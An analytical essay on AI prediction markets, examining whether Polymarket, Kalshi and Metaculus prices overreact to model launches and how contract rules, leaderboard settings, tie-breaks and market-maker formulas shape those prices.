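OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, but Google won that month's Polymarket contract. Traders who bought OpenAI because of the launch and held until the contract settled lost their whole stake. The launch can't have been much of a surprise, though, because shortly beforehand traders had put the chance of a release by August 10 at 75%, according to Digital Money Box's *Betting Markets Suggest Open AI Will Release GPT-5 This Week*.

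An expected launch should move prices less than a surprising one. Suppose OpenAI had a 40% chance of leading in August if it released GPT-5 and no chance otherwise. If the release was 75% likely, OpenAI's contract was worth 30 cents before the release and 40 cents after. More generally, when traders consider a release 75% likely, its arrival justifies a price rise of at most a third, unless it also reveals something about the model's quality.

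Launch day revealed little about GPT-5's quality. Fortune (2025) reported that it would take days or weeks of testing to find out whether the model had put OpenAI back on top. Accrue's *Which company has best AI model end of August?* shows that the contract depended on Arena votes, with the site's adjustment for answer style switched off. If OpenAI's price rose at launch and fell once voters had compared the models, the fall was a response to new information. This pattern would count as overreaction only if such falls outweighed further rises across many launches.

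By contrast, Google's price on Kalshi's year-end contract jumped to over 91% after the Gemini 3 launch and didn't reverse, because Google won. Someone who bought at 91 cents made about 10% in a few weeks. If anything, that price was too low, though a contract correctly priced at 91% would also usually win.

Prices also moved sharply in the right direction on GPT-5.5. Polymarket's contract on a release by April 23, 2026 rose from 64% to 93% in a week after a leak from OpenAI's coding tool, according to *Market Odds Surge for GPT-5.5 Release Amid Speculation and Leaks* (Miller, 2026). The contract for April 30 rose from 89% to 98.9%. OpenAI released the model that month. Such a leak can settle most of the uncertainty, so the 29-point jump may have been proportionate.

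The best candidates for overreaction are xAI's two weeks in first place and the excitement over DeepSeek, the Chinese laboratory that released its R1 model in January 2025. Traders gave xAI a 35% chance of being in first place at the end of the year. It was not, but a correctly priced 35-cent contract loses 65% of the time. Rivals also had nine months to release better models, and the price would have been too high if traders had underestimated how many such releases to expect.

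After DeepSeek released R1, traders put the chance that a Chinese model would take first place above 40%, and by late December the price was around 2%. That drop is weaker evidence of overreaction than it looks, because a contract on whether something will happen by a deadline loses value every day that it doesn't happen. Suppose the contract ran to the end of 2025, stood at 40% at the end of January, and the monthly chance stayed constant. That chance would be about 4.5%, which compounds to 40% over eleven months. With a week left, the correct price would be a little over 1%.

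The passage of time alone could therefore explain the whole fall. The mid-year price is a better test. If only time had passed, the price should have been about 23% in mid-July. A much lower price by then, with no bad news about Chinese models, would have suggested that the January price was too high.

Anthropic's price to lead at the end of June 2026 fell just after it released Claude Fable 5 on June 9. Struct showed Anthropic at 91% on June 10 and 84% on June 11, while Google rose from about 7% to 13%. On June 12 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access, and Anthropic temporarily withdrew the model. Anthropic still won the month, so traders who sold at 84 cents gave up 16 cents. That loss doesn't show whether 84% was too low, because traders who expected trouble for the model were right about that.

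Small moves are even harder to judge. In October, Meta's price for the month-end contract rose from about 1.5% to 3.5% after it launched its Muse Wonder models, according to *AI模型競賽白熱化 谷歌十月稱霸預測市場* (吳, 2026). Meta lost, but that was very likely at either price, so the result doesn't show whether the rise was justified. If such jumps were unjustified and the true chance stayed at 1.5%, it would take about 150 unrelated contracts for the two-point error to reach twice its standard error.

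These episodes are also a biased sample, since a launch that leaves prices unchanged seldom makes a newsletter.

### How long does a leader last?

A company's current lead is recent news, so one rough test is to compare the leader's price with how often past leaders kept their place. Google won the first six of Polymarket's 15 month-end contracts from August 2025 to October 2026, Anthropic won the next eight, and Google won the last. The table shows how often a month's winner also won a given number of months later. The last column uses only the results that traders knew on August 14, 2026, when Anthropic's year-end contract was priced at 66.2%.

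| Months later | All results to October 2026 | Results known on August 14, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 of 14 (86%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| 2 | 10 of 13 (77%) | 8 of 10 (80%) |
| 3 | 8 of 12 (67%) | 6 of 9 (67%) |
| 4 | 6 of 11 (55%) | 4 of 8 (50%) |
| 5 | 4 of 10 (40%) | 2 of 7 (29%) |
| 6 | 2 of 9 (22%) | 0 of 6 (0%) |

December 31 was four and a half months away, so the record known at the time suggests a chance of 29% to 50%. By that standard, Anthropic's price was at least 16 points too high.

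But all the failures in the last column come from one event, when Anthropic overtook Google in February. Every four-month interval that spans that event counts as a failure, so one change of leader produces four failures out of eight. In the same record, the lead had changed once in 11 monthly opportunities, or 9% of the time. If the leader has a 9% risk of being overtaken each month, it has a 65% chance of keeping the lead for four and a half months, which almost exactly matches the price traders were paying.

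The sample is too small to choose between these answers. One change in 11 months is compatible with a monthly risk from 0.2% to 41%, at 95% confidence. The leader's chance of staying in the lead until December could therefore have been from 9% to 99%.

With hindsight, the long-dated prices look somewhat high. The lead changed twice in 14 opportunities over the whole record, a monthly risk of one in seven. The next table applies that rate to the leader prices reported so far. One column assumes a company that loses the lead never regains it. The other assumes the lead passes back and forth between two companies at the same rate, which gives the current leader a ½(1 + (5/7)^t) chance of leading after t months.

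| Date of price | Leader | Time left | Price | No return | Free return | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late December 2025 | Google | 3 months | 74% | 63% | 68% | Lost |
| Late December 2025 | Google | 6 months | 65% | 40% | 57% | Lost |
| June 10, 2026 | Anthropic | 20 days | 91% | 90% | 90% | Won |
| August 14, 2026 | Anthropic | 4.5 months | 66% | 50% | 61% | Open |
| November 24, 2026 | Google | 6 days | 97% | 97% | 97% | Open |

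Prices near a deadline closely match the historical rate, while those with months to run are 5 to 25 points above it. This pattern in the table is consistent with traders overestimating how long a current lead will last. However, nobody could have known the rate in December 2025, when Google had won all four months resolved so far. The two contracts Google lost also both failed because Anthropic overtook it, so they amount to one miss.

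Traders may pay too much for a lead because they give too little thought to future models. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta released 44 major models, or roughly one a week, between January and November 18, 2026, according to Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026). At that rate, a trader who bought Anthropic in August should have expected about 19 more major models before the end of the year. Anthropic would release some of them itself, but any of the others could overtake it.

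Kalshi runs a market on which company will lead LiveBench's coding table on December 31. LiveBench is a benchmark whose maintainers regularly rewrite the questions. In late August, Anthropic led with 85.99 points and its contract cost nearly 60 cents, but the median forecast of an eight-member panel gave it only a 35% chance of finishing first, according to 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026).

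The panel put OpenAI slightly ahead, at 36.7%, and gave 9.5% to companies with no contract on Kalshi. Seven of the eight members thought that a coding version of GPT-5.6, which OpenAI hadn't released, was most likely to change the contest. The panel may be wrong, and it stakes no money, but its disagreement with traders concerns the point in doubt, which is how well today's ranking predicts December's.

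October is the best evidence against the view that AI markets give too much weight to the latest news. Anthropic had won eight months in a row, and the previous month's winner had won again in 12 of 13 cases, so someone who relied only on that record would have given Anthropic a 92% chance. By October 13, traders had Google at 70% and Anthropic at 23%. PYMNTS's *Google Tops AI Smarts Ranking as OpenAI Slashes Prices* describes two major Google launches, one in mid-October and the other on October 28. Google won, so in one of the only two months when the lead changed, traders who followed the latest developments did far better than the historical rule.

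### A forecast that keeps moving away

The expected date for general AI on Metaculus moved later during a year full of model launches, the opposite of what should have happened if excitement about new models distorted forecasts. The site has a question on when the first "weakly general AI" will meet a set of written criteria. On August 31, 2025, the median forecast was April 19, 2027, 596 days away. On July 26, 2026, after 329 days, the median was August 23, 2028, which was 759 days away and 492 days later than the earlier forecast.

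A rational forecaster would expect some of that movement. Suppose the event has the same chance of happening each day, given that it hasn't happened yet. The median wait then stays the same however long nothing has happened, so after 329 uneventful days the median date should be 329 days later. This accounts for two-thirds of the change and leaves 163 days to explain.

Forecasters can rationally expect a longer remaining wait as time passes if they don't know how hard the problem is. Suppose the milestone is equally likely to be easy, with a 50% chance of arriving in any one year, or hard, with a 50% chance over any six years. The median wait is then about 2.2 years. If a year passes without the milestone or any other news, the hard case becomes more likely, and the median remaining wait grows to about 3.0 years.

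A forecaster who puts most of the probability near one date, perhaps because laboratories have announced a schedule, should move the median by less than a day for each day that passes without the milestone. How far the median should move depends on the whole forecast distribution, which can't be inferred from two medians alone.

The series therefore doesn't show the date moving earlier with each launch. Forecasters may have been too excited in August 2025 and calmed down since. They might also have looked more closely at the question's criteria, or different people might have been forecasting, which would matter because Metaculus gives recent forecasts more weight. Traders on Kalshi moved in the same direction during 2025, when the price of a contract on OpenAI announcing AGI by 2030 slowly declined.

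### Weak news and strong news

Research on other markets suggests that the answer depends on how strong the news is as evidence. Augenblick and colleagues found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. They began with an experiment in which 500 people judged which of two decks a card had come from. One deck held more diamonds and the other more spades. The researchers varied the mix, so that a card's suit was sometimes almost worthless as evidence and sometimes close to proof.

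The strength of a piece of evidence, S, is the log odds that it should produce in someone who starts at 50%. The participants behaved as if the strength were

0.88 · S^0.76.

The exponent is below 1, so weak evidence seems stronger than it is and strong evidence seems weaker. The table shows the formula's results converted back into probabilities.

| Belief the evidence justifies | Belief the formula predicts |
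|---|---|
| 51% | 52% |
| 55% | 56% |
| 64% | 64% |
| 75% | 72% |
| 90% | 83% |

The errors shrank with practice and were larger among people who scored poorly on a test of careful reasoning. When participants could buy evidence, they bought too many weak signals and too few strong ones.

Applied to a market, these estimates imply that the price overshoots by at most about 1.5 percentage points in response to a single piece of evidence, whatever the starting price. If a launch moves a contract by 30 points, this kind of overshoot can't have added much to the jump, and the price probably moved too little. Overreaction is more likely in response to the constant rumors, partial benchmark results and executives' hints that each justify a move of a cent or less.

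Traders on real exchanges show the same pattern. Augenblick and colleagues used prices from trades made during play in more than 21,000 games on Betfair, a British betting exchange, between 2006 and 2014. They divided each game into 24 periods and compared the average movement in each period with the average fall in uncertainty, which should match. They did the same with options on the S&P 500 stock index from 1996 to 2018, using the probabilities that option prices imply for where the index will end up.

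They then fitted a line,

movement = constant + slope · fall in uncertainty.

If markets reacted correctly, the constant would be zero and the slope would be 1. A positive constant means that prices move even when there is little to learn, and a slope below 1 means that they move too little in response to informative news. The last column of the table gives the size of a single price change at which overreaction turns into underreaction.

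| Market | Events | Constant | Slope | Switch from over- to underreaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soccer | 6,584 | 0.0009 | 0.918 | 10 points |
| Basketball | 5,176 | 0.0018 | 0.806 | 10 points |
| Baseball | 3,927 | 0.0026 | 0.889 | 15 points |
| Hockey | 4,123 | 0.0018 | 0.945 | 18 points |
| American football | 1,390 | 0.0015 | 0.912 | 13 points |
| S&P 500 options, adjusted for risk | 955 | 0.0060 | 0.733 | 15 points |

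Every market shows both errors, though hockey's slope is not distinguishable from 1 when the researchers use 12 periods instead of 24. Soccer has the most data, about 4.6 million trades, and its result is among the mildest. A price that rose about two cents and fell back in each period would produce a constant of 0.0009.

The errors almost cancel over a whole match. If a match's contract trades at 50 cents at kickoff, the constant adds about 0.022 to total movement over the 24 periods, and the low slope removes about 0.021. In the options data, the excess movement is larger and lasts until roughly ten trading days before the options expire. After that, prices move too little.

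Studies of individual shares also suggest that investors react too little to big news. Augenblick and colleagues note that after a company announces its earnings, its share price tends to keep drifting in the direction it first moved. A flagship model launch is more like an earnings announcement than a day of ordinary market chatter.

### Does this apply to AI contracts?

The difference between distant and near deadlines is the finding most likely to carry over to AI markets. A model released in March is weak evidence of who will lead in December, because dozens of other models will come out in between, so traders in year-end contracts should tend to overreact to it. In the last days of a month-end contract, a new Arena score can be nearly decisive, and traders should tend to underreact to it. xAI's spike in March 2025, Google's rise to 91% after Gemini 3, and the leader prices, which were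 too high only far from the deadline, all fit this prediction. They don't test it, because the outcomes were already known.

The pattern may not hold in AI markets. In sports and options, news arrives steadily and usually becomes more informative as the end approaches, so the researchers could use time as a stand-in for the strength of the evidence. AI news arrives irregularly: a leak in the second week of a month can reveal how a release contract will resolve, and the final week may bring no news.

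Many small overreactions also may not add up to a large one. In another part of the experiment, participants gave too little weight to the number of signals they had received. Ten favorable rumors about a model might therefore move a trader less than ten times as much as one rumor would, and perhaps less than they should.

The way traders bet can make prices underreact to news even if every trader interprets it correctly, as in a model by Ottaviani and Sørensen that Augenblick and colleagues cite. This can also happen in Manski's model, where traders stake their whole budgets. Suppose their beliefs are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, so that the price is 50 cents. If news then doubles everyone's odds, a trader who began at 50% now believes 67%, but the price rises only to about 59 cents. As the price rises, each optimist's budget buys fewer contracts, while the remaining pessimists can bet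 against the milestone more cheaply.

Other traders could push prices too far. Lance! describes buying xAI at 9 cents in the hope of selling at 30 after an announcement, without waiting for December. Someone who trades this way has to predict how other people will react, but not who will finish first. If enough traders do it, a launch could move the price more than anyone's estimate of the outcome would justify. The card experiment has no equivalent, because its participants had nothing to resell.

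There were barely enough launches in 2026 to attempt the regression. Suppose that launch-day price changes have a standard deviation of 10 points and that prices vary by another 15 points over the following weeks for unrelated reasons. With 44 launches, the standard error of b would be about 0.23, so the test could reliably detect overreaction only if nearly half of the average jump later disappeared. The true standard error would be larger because twelve of the launches came within six weeks of one another, and a price that falls after one company's launch may be responding to a rival's.

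## How do contract rules and trading mechanisms move the price?

A contract pays according to its written rules, which its title can describe poorly, so a trader can be right that a new model is the best in the world and still lose money. In November 2024, Kalshi notified the CFTC of a contract on "the difference in capability" between the best OpenAI and the best Google language model. Kalshi's *CFTC Regulation 40.2(a) Notification* (2024) defines that difference as the gap between the two models' Arena scores on a given date. Either company could change the outcome by making its model's answers more pleasant to read, without making the model more capable.

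### What "best" meant in August 2025

Polymarket's contract on the best model of August 2025 drew $7.5 million. Google won despite the launch of GPT-5. The result looks odd because CSET, a Georgetown University policy research center, reported that GPT-5 ranked first in every Arena category.

The rules may explain this. According to Accrue's copy of them, the winner was the company whose model had the highest score at noon Eastern time on August 31 with "style control" off. CSET was probably describing Arena's default table, which had style control on. GPT-5 could also have lost its lead later in the month, so the setting may not have been the whole reason.

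Style control is a correction for the way an answer looks. Arena hides the models' names from voters, but they may still prefer a longer or more neatly formatted answer even if it is no more accurate. Arena normally turns the votes into scores by assuming that the log odds of A beating B equal the difference between the two models' strengths. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added a term for length:

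log odds that A wins = (strength of A − strength of B) + γ · z,

where z = (length of A − length of B)/(length of A + length of B).

The number γ, which the votes determine, measures how much voters reward length. Dividing by the combined length makes 20 extra tokens (word fragments) matter more in a short answer. An answer of 520 tokens against one of 500 gives a z of 0.02, while 40 against 20 gives 0.33. Similar terms cover headings, bold type and lists.

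Suppose voters prefer A to B 52% of the time, which puts A about 14 points ahead. A's answers average 600 tokens and B's 400, so z is 0.2. If γ is 0.5, the extra length accounts for 17 points. With style control on, A trails by 3 points, so B wins on the same votes.

When Li and colleagues applied the correction for length and formatting in 2024, the rankings changed enough to matter to a trader. GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. Length mattered far more than formatting. But the researchers warned that they had only observed votes, not run an experiment. An answer that explains its reasoning may be both longer and better, and the correction would then remove some real quality. The rankings are therefore an imperfect measure of which model is best, with or without the correction.

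Polymarket responded by offering both versions. Accrue's *Will Company I have the top AI model on September 30?* belongs to a contract for the following month that used the default setting, with style control on. But a contract tied to "the default" could change meaning before it resolves if Arena changes that setting. Arena later developed a further correction for emotional tone and emojis, and announced in *Sentiment Control* that it planned to add it to every category. Polymarket's 2026 contract *Best AI model on August 31* avoids relying on the default by giving the address of the exact table and requiring that its adjustments be set to "None".

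### Ties and closing times

Under the August 2025 rules, a tie between two models would have gone to the company whose name came first in the alphabet, so Google would have beaten OpenAI. This rule matters little unless the race is close. Suppose the two companies' best models are equally strong, their scores are published as whole numbers, and the gap between those scores has a standard deviation of 10 points. The models will tie about 4% of the time. Google's contract is then worth 52 cents and OpenAI's 48, because Google wins the ties.

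Kalshi has handled ties between AI models in several ways. Its rules for picking the top model, *TOPMODEL*, use a column that Arena called Rank (UB), in which a model is first unless another model is better by more than the margins of error. If several models share first place, the rules compare their scores, then their numbers of votes, and finally their release dates. But according to Robinhood's *Best AI at the end of 2025*, a tie under Rank (UB) made every option lose in Kalshi's year-end contract for 2025.

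Such ties can easily happen. ITHome's *Arena 公布新一轮 AI 大模型周榜* (2026) reproduces the ranking for October 5–11, 2026, in which Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 1,525, plus or minus 9 points, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 1,507, plus or minus 8. The bottom of Google's range, 1,516, was one point above the top of Anthropic's, 1,515. If Google's margin of error had been one point wider, the two would have tied, and under the 2025 rule nobody would have won, despite Google's 18-point lead. Traders who paid 91 cents for Google in late 2025 were also betting against such an overlap, so part of the 9-cent gap between that price and $1 may have reflected the tie rule rather than doubt about Gemini 3.

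The closing time can also affect which model wins. Kalshi checks Arena's leaderboard at 10 a.m. and Polymarket at noon, so an update between the two could give the exchanges different winners. Arena lists a new model only after it has collected enough votes, so a model released on the 29th of the month may not count even if it is better than every model listed.

Kalshi's terms for contracts like the year-long one on xAI require first place on only one day. A new model with few votes can reach the top by luck, and that settles the contract even if later votes push the model down. Some of such a contract's value therefore comes from the chance of a lucky ranking.

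### Tuning a model for the voters

Developers can improve their position on Arena without improving their models in any other way. In April 2025, Meta took second place with a version of Llama 4 Maverick tuned for conversation. The version it released to the public ranked far lower. Arena tightened its policies and said Meta should have made the difference clearer.

Weeks later, researchers reported that some companies had tested many private versions of their models on Arena and published only the scores they liked. They counted 27 from Meta before the release of Llama 4. They also found that developers of closed models received far more of Arena's data than developers of open ones, and that training on such data could improve a model's results with Arena's voters.

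Choosing the highest of several scores inflates the reported score even if all the versions are equally good. A margin of error of 9 points corresponds to a standard error of about 4.6, so the highest score among ten equally good versions will be about 7 points too high on average. That is more than the 6-point gap between second and sixth place in that October ranking.

Arena replied that any developer could test models before release, and that new votes soon remove the advantage of picking a lucky score. New votes do reduce errors due to luck. If the first 5,000 votes put a model 7 points too high and the next 45,000 are unbiased, the error shrinks to 0.7 points. But a month-end contract may resolve before most of those votes arrive, and new votes don't remove an advantage that comes from training a model to please voters, because people do prefer its answers.

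A company that is good at pleasing Arena's voters deserves a higher price in a contract that pays on their votes, so tuning isn't a reason for a trader to think that a leaderboard price is wrong. But it is a mistake to quote that price as the chance that the company will have the most capable model.

Using several rankings would make tuning harder. Rankings often disagree. TechCentral's *AI Barometer* (2026) found in early July that Claude Fable 5 led Arena's text table, Claude Opus 4.8 led a test of office work, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 led a set of software problems. A contract could resolve to the company that led most of the rankings, but this creates new ties. In the October ranking, Google led Arena's overall and coding tables, while Anthropic led those for agents and web design. A contract on those four tables would have been tied two to two and settled by the tiebreak rule.

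### When nobody on the list wins

Kalshi's contract on the best coding model at the end of 2026 doesn't depend on voters' tastes because it uses LiveBench, whose tests have right and wrong answers. But Kalshi lists only nine companies, and 商傳媒 reports that all nine contracts will pay nothing if an unlisted company finishes first.

A company without a contract could take first place. In late August, a model from Abacus.AI, which has no contract, was fifth with 82.47 points, about three and a half behind the leader. Abacus.AI had built it by further training Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and any other company could do something similar. If the forecasting panel's 9.5% for unlisted companies is right, the prices of the nine contracts should add up to 90.5 cents. Rescaling them to add up to 100%, as analysts often do, would then turn Anthropic's 60 cents into 66%,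 six points too high.

The simplest way to account for unlisted competitors is to add an "Other" contract that pays if one of them wins, as Polymarket did in its August 2026 market on the best model. The price of "Other" gives an estimate of that probability, though traders still have to judge the chances of companies they may never have heard of.

The two exchanges also treat LiveBench ties differently. Under Kalshi's *CODINGMODEL* rules, companies that tie for first share the dollar, so a Yes contract on one of them pays 50 cents if two tie and 33 cents if three do. Polymarket's 2025 version, according to Accrue, gave the whole dollar to the tied company that came first alphabetically. Kalshi counts score revisions made before the deadline but ignores later ones. LiveBench's maintainers regularly replace its questions, so the leader could change without anyone releasing a model.

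### Names and announcements

Contracts on GPT-5 required traders to forecast OpenAI's choice of name as well as its progress. Struct's *Will GPT-5 be released on August 7?* covers one such contract, which had 1,305 traders and $2 million in volume. To count, the model had to be called GPT-5 or be recognized as the successor to GPT-4, and a model called GPT-4.5 or similar didn't qualify. If OpenAI had given the same model a more modest name, the contract might have paid nothing.

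The rules also had to define a release. Polymarket counted an open beta or an open waiting list, but not a closed beta. Kalshi's *MODELRELEASE* rules also exclude a closed beta, but they count a release to only some paying members. It isn't obvious whether Kalshi's rules would count a model that its developer sells only to a few approved customers. This matters in practice because Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026 with much tighter access than Fable 5.

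Vague wording can lead to costly disputes. In *It's Not on the House*, written after a dispute over a bet on the rapper Cardi B, the law firm Steptoe recommends drafting contract terms clearly and comprehensively. Clearer rules reduce disputes, but they can also make a contract less relevant to the question people care about, and AGI contracts are the best example.

Kalshi's contract on whether any company will achieve AGI pays out on an announcement, and its rules for what counts are very clear. Under the rules in Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?*, a company has to state explicitly that it has achieved, attained, reached or developed AGI. "AGI-like" and "near-AGI" don't count. At least two of the listed news outlets must have covered the company's finances or profile, but its system doesn't have to pass any test. A start-up seeking attention could therefore trigger a payout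 with a press release, so the 71% price for an announcement before 2030 shouldn't be read as a 71% chance of AGI by then.

A rough calculation shows how far apart the two can be. Suppose there is a 20% chance that some company builds AGI before the deadline. Suppose also that a company would announce it 60% of the time if it existed, and that somebody would announce it 15% of the time if it didn't. The contract is then worth

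0.20 × 0.60 + 0.80 × 0.15 = 0.24,

or 24 cents. The price is close to the chance of AGI, but only by coincidence, since half of it comes from false announcements. If companies became more willing to use the word, the price would rise without any technical progress at all.

Polymarket's contract on OpenAI alone stood at 12% in early June. ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?* classifies the contract's rules as relying on several sources with no way to settle disagreements between them, so more depends on the cryptocurrency holders who vote on disputes. If there is a 3% chance that they decide wrongly, whichever way the contract should resolve, a contract on an impossible event is worth 3 cents and a contract on a certain event is worth 97 cents. A price of 12 cents then implies a 9.6% chance of a real announcement. Such a price would pass a calibration check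 and still overstate the chance of the event.

Metaculus took the opposite approach with its question on "weakly general AI", which depends on performance instead of announcements. A single system has to do four things:

- pass a Turing test of the kind once used for the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a contest last held in 2019;
- score at least 90% on a hard set of Winograd schemas, which test whether a reader can tell what a pronoun refers to;
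- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, using images of the pages and having had fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
- learn to explore all 24 rooms of the video game Montezuma's Revenge in the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

Current models are far better at mathematics than the SAT condition requires. The obstacle is the limit on training data, because companies train their models on web text that almost certainly includes more than ten SAT exams. The video-game condition also limits practice, and nobody has much reason to run the Turing test. So the question can stay open for years after systems have the abilities it was meant to measure. The median forecast was once February 2026, and that month passed without a resolution.

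Looser conditions would let the question resolve sooner but would bring back arguments over whether a system qualified. Separate questions on each condition would be more useful for forecasting AI's abilities, because they would show whether forecasters doubt that machines can meet the conditions or doubt that anyone will arrange the tests.

### From a trade to a price

Even with perfect rules, the price depends on how the exchange matches buyers and sellers. Kalshi and Polymarket use order books, which are lists of waiting offers. Suppose people are offering to sell 50 contracts at 31 cents, 100 at 33 and 200 at 40. A buyer who wants 200 at once will take the first two offers and 50 contracts from the third. The buyer pays an average of about 34 cents, but the last trade is at 40, and a news site that quotes it will report that the odds jumped nine points. The same order would hardly have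 moved the price if thousands of contracts had been on offer at 31.

An order book also depends on traders being willing to post offers. Traders who leave an offer up during a launch risk selling to someone who read the announcement before they did, so they have a reason to withdraw their offers when news arrives. As a result, a market can have the fewest offers when it is getting the most attention.

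An automated market maker avoids this by always offering a price, which it calculates from past trades. The best-known formula is the economist Robin Hanson's logarithmic rule,

price = 1/(1 + e^(−q/b)),

where q is the number of yes shares sold minus the number of no shares, and b sets the depth of the market. At the start q is zero and the price is 50%. If b is 100, selling 20 yes shares raises the price to 55%, but if b is 1,000 it rises only to 50.5%.

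The rule charges each buyer for the price increase she causes. Buying yes shares to raise the price from p to p′ costs b · ln((1 − p)/(1 − p′)). The table shows how the choice of b affects traders and the sponsor who funds the market.

| | b = 100 | b = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Price after someone buys 20 yes shares at 50% | 55% | 50.5% |
| Cost of moving the price from 50% to 60% | $22 | $223 |
| Expected profit from correcting a 40% price to a true 50% | $2.04 | $20.41 |
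| Most the sponsor can lose | $69 | $693 |

In the shallow market, one enthusiast with $22 can move the price by ten points, and few people will spend an evening reading benchmark results to earn $2 by correcting it. A larger subsidy reduces the effect of careless trades and increases the reward for good information. A $693 subsidy would have been significant for the Arena-score contract, which had drawn $5,844 from 71 traders, but it would be trivial for popular leaderboard contracts.

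Depth also makes it harder for traders who are right to move the price. The same $22 moves a 50% price only to 51.1% when b is 1,000. If the person who understands a leak has little money and nobody follows her, the price in the deeper market will move too little. A subsidy can therefore replace one error with another, unless it also attracts more money from informed traders.

Manifold sets prices with a version of the constant-product rule. In its simplest form, the market holds a pool of yes and no shares and keeps the product of the two numbers constant. The yes price is the number of no shares divided by the total. Suppose the pool has 100 of each, so the yes price is 50%. A trader who spends 10 units of play money adds 10 shares of each kind, then takes out yes shares until the product is 10,000 again. The pool now has 110 no shares and 90.9 yes shares, so the yes price is 54.8%. If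 the pool had started with 1,000 of each, the same purchase would have raised the price to only 50.5%.

Around 50%, Manifold's rule is almost the same as Hanson's with b equal to the pool, but the two differ at the extremes. Raising a price from 2% to 5% costs $3.11 under Hanson's rule with b set to 100, and 8.66 units of play money under Manifold's with an equivalent pool, so longshot prices are harder to move on Manifold.

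But under both rules, bringing the price back down takes about thirty times as much money as raising it. A trader who wants to lower the price has to buy "No" shares, which cost at least 95 cents each. Under Hanson's rule she stakes $92, and if the true chance is 2% she can expect to make $1.21. She may have to wait months for that profit, and tying up her money adds to her costs. A few hopeful buyers can therefore keep an unlikely AI outcome overpriced even in a market that always has an offer available.

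### How Metaculus weighs new forecasts

The way Metaculus combines forecasts also affects how fast its published number moves. According to its documentation, the site keeps each person's latest forecast, numbers them from oldest (1) to newest, and gives forecast number k a weight proportional to

e^√k.

For yes-or-no questions it then takes the weighted median, and for dates it averages the forecasters' distributions with the same weights.

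These weights heavily favor recent forecasts. With 100 forecasters, the newest 13 forecasts have half the total weight. With 400 forecasters, the newest 26 do, and with 1,600, the newest 54. The site uses these weights because many people forecast once and never return. Suppose news should move everyone to 70%, and forecasters update one at a time. On a question with 400 forecasters, the weighted median reaches 70% after 26 have updated, while an ordinary median would need about 200.

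The same weights magnify the effect of a few excited forecasters. Suppose 400 forecasts are spread evenly from 20% to 60%, with a median of 40%. A laboratory releases an impressive model, and 20 enthusiasts raise their forecasts to 70% while everyone else leaves theirs unchanged. Those 20 people are 5% of the forecasters but have 41% of the weight. The published forecast rises to 54%, whereas an unweighted median would have risen only to 41%.

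If 20 of the others then return and confirm their old forecasts, which were spread like the rest, the published number falls to 47%. Half of the jump has disappeared without any further news. This would appear as a b of −0.5 in the regression for detecting overreaction, partly because of the formula and partly because excited people tend to show up first.

A small group can have this effect on real questions. The median on one of the site's AGI questions, which had 298 forecasters at the time, moved from 2043 to 2039 in a week with fewer than 18 new predictions. Those forecasters may have been right, and a slower formula would have kept their information from showing in the median. If the site also published an unweighted median, readers could see how much of a sudden move came from a few recent forecasts.

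## Who sets the prices, and what draws their attention?

A launch can change who is trading as well as what traders believe. If it attracts newcomers, and most of them buy contracts on the company in the headlines, the price of those contracts can rise too far even if every established trader reads the news correctly.

Suppose the established traders have $100,000 between them and give a laboratory a 30% chance of leading at the end of the year. It releases a good model, the correct probability becomes 36%, and they all see this. News coverage also brings in new traders with $20,000, who put the chance at 60%. With the logarithmic utility that Wolfers and Zitzewitz assumed, the price is the average belief weighted by money:

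(100 × 36 + 20 × 60)/120 = 40 cents.

That is four cents too high. The excess equals the newcomers' share of the money, one-sixth, times the 24 points by which they overestimate the chance. If they lose interest and sell, the price falls back to 36 cents.

The established traders can see the mistake, but they would make little money by correcting it. A No contract costs 60 cents and is worth 64 on average, an expected profit of 6.7%, but buyers lose their whole stake 36% of the time. At those odds, a trader with $10,000 and logarithmic utility stakes $1,000 and expects to make $67. The 40-cent Yes price already reflects these bets. Another $100,000 from people who know the right answer would cut the excess from 4 cents to 2.2, but only if those people were watching the contract.

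### Evidence from shares

The best-known evidence that attention drives buying comes from the stock market. In *All That Glitters*, Brad Barber and Terrance Odean (2008) argue that people buying a stock have thousands to choose from and consider only those that catch their eye. When people sell, they usually choose among the few stocks they own. Attention should therefore bring in more individual buyers than sellers, whether the news is good or bad.

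Customers of a large discount broker behaved this way in the 1990s, making nearly twice as many purchases as sales both in shares with unusually heavy trading and in shares that had fallen very sharply the day before. The buying after sharp falls is more telling, because optimism about good news can't explain it. Professional money managers didn't show the pattern.

*Attention-Induced Trading and Returns* (Barber, Huang and colleagues, 2022) found that the shares users of the trading app Robinhood bought most intensely each day lost about 4.7% over the following month, after adjusting for the market. Robinhood also offers Kalshi's AI contracts, so some of the same people may trade those too.

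Still, the argument fits contracts less well than shares. A trader who thinks the market is too excited about a new model can buy No without owning anything first, and a leaderboard market lists perhaps ten companies, few enough to consider them all. For attention to push AI prices up, newcomers would need some other reason to prefer Yes, such as not thinking about No. The high early prices on Manifold are consistent with that, but they come from markets on all topics and could have other causes.

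### Do launches draw a crowd to AI contracts?

The Information reported nearly $10 million in bets on an OpenAI model during one week in December 2025, which shows that a release can attract money. Without figures for the weeks before, we can't tell whether betting spiked. Even a spike wouldn't necessarily mean that new traders had arrived, because trading in a release contract tends to rise near the deadline, when there is most to learn.

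In October 2026, however, the month-end leaderboard contracts drew only about an eighth of their December 2025 volume, even though Google had two major launches and the lead changed hands that month. Launches had become so frequent by then that each one may have seemed less remarkable.

Polymarket's records of individual accounts could help test the mechanism. Trading volume can't, because every trade has a buyer and a seller. A researcher could list the launches in advance and count how many accounts made their first AI trade in the two days after each one, compared with an ordinary two-day period. The researcher could then add up what those accounts bought, counting Yes on the launching company as one direction and No on it, or Yes on a rival, as the other. If attention is the cause, newcomers should on balance bet on the launching company, and its price should later fall back furthest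 after the launches where they bought most. Newcomers should also earn less than established traders who bought the same contract on the same day.

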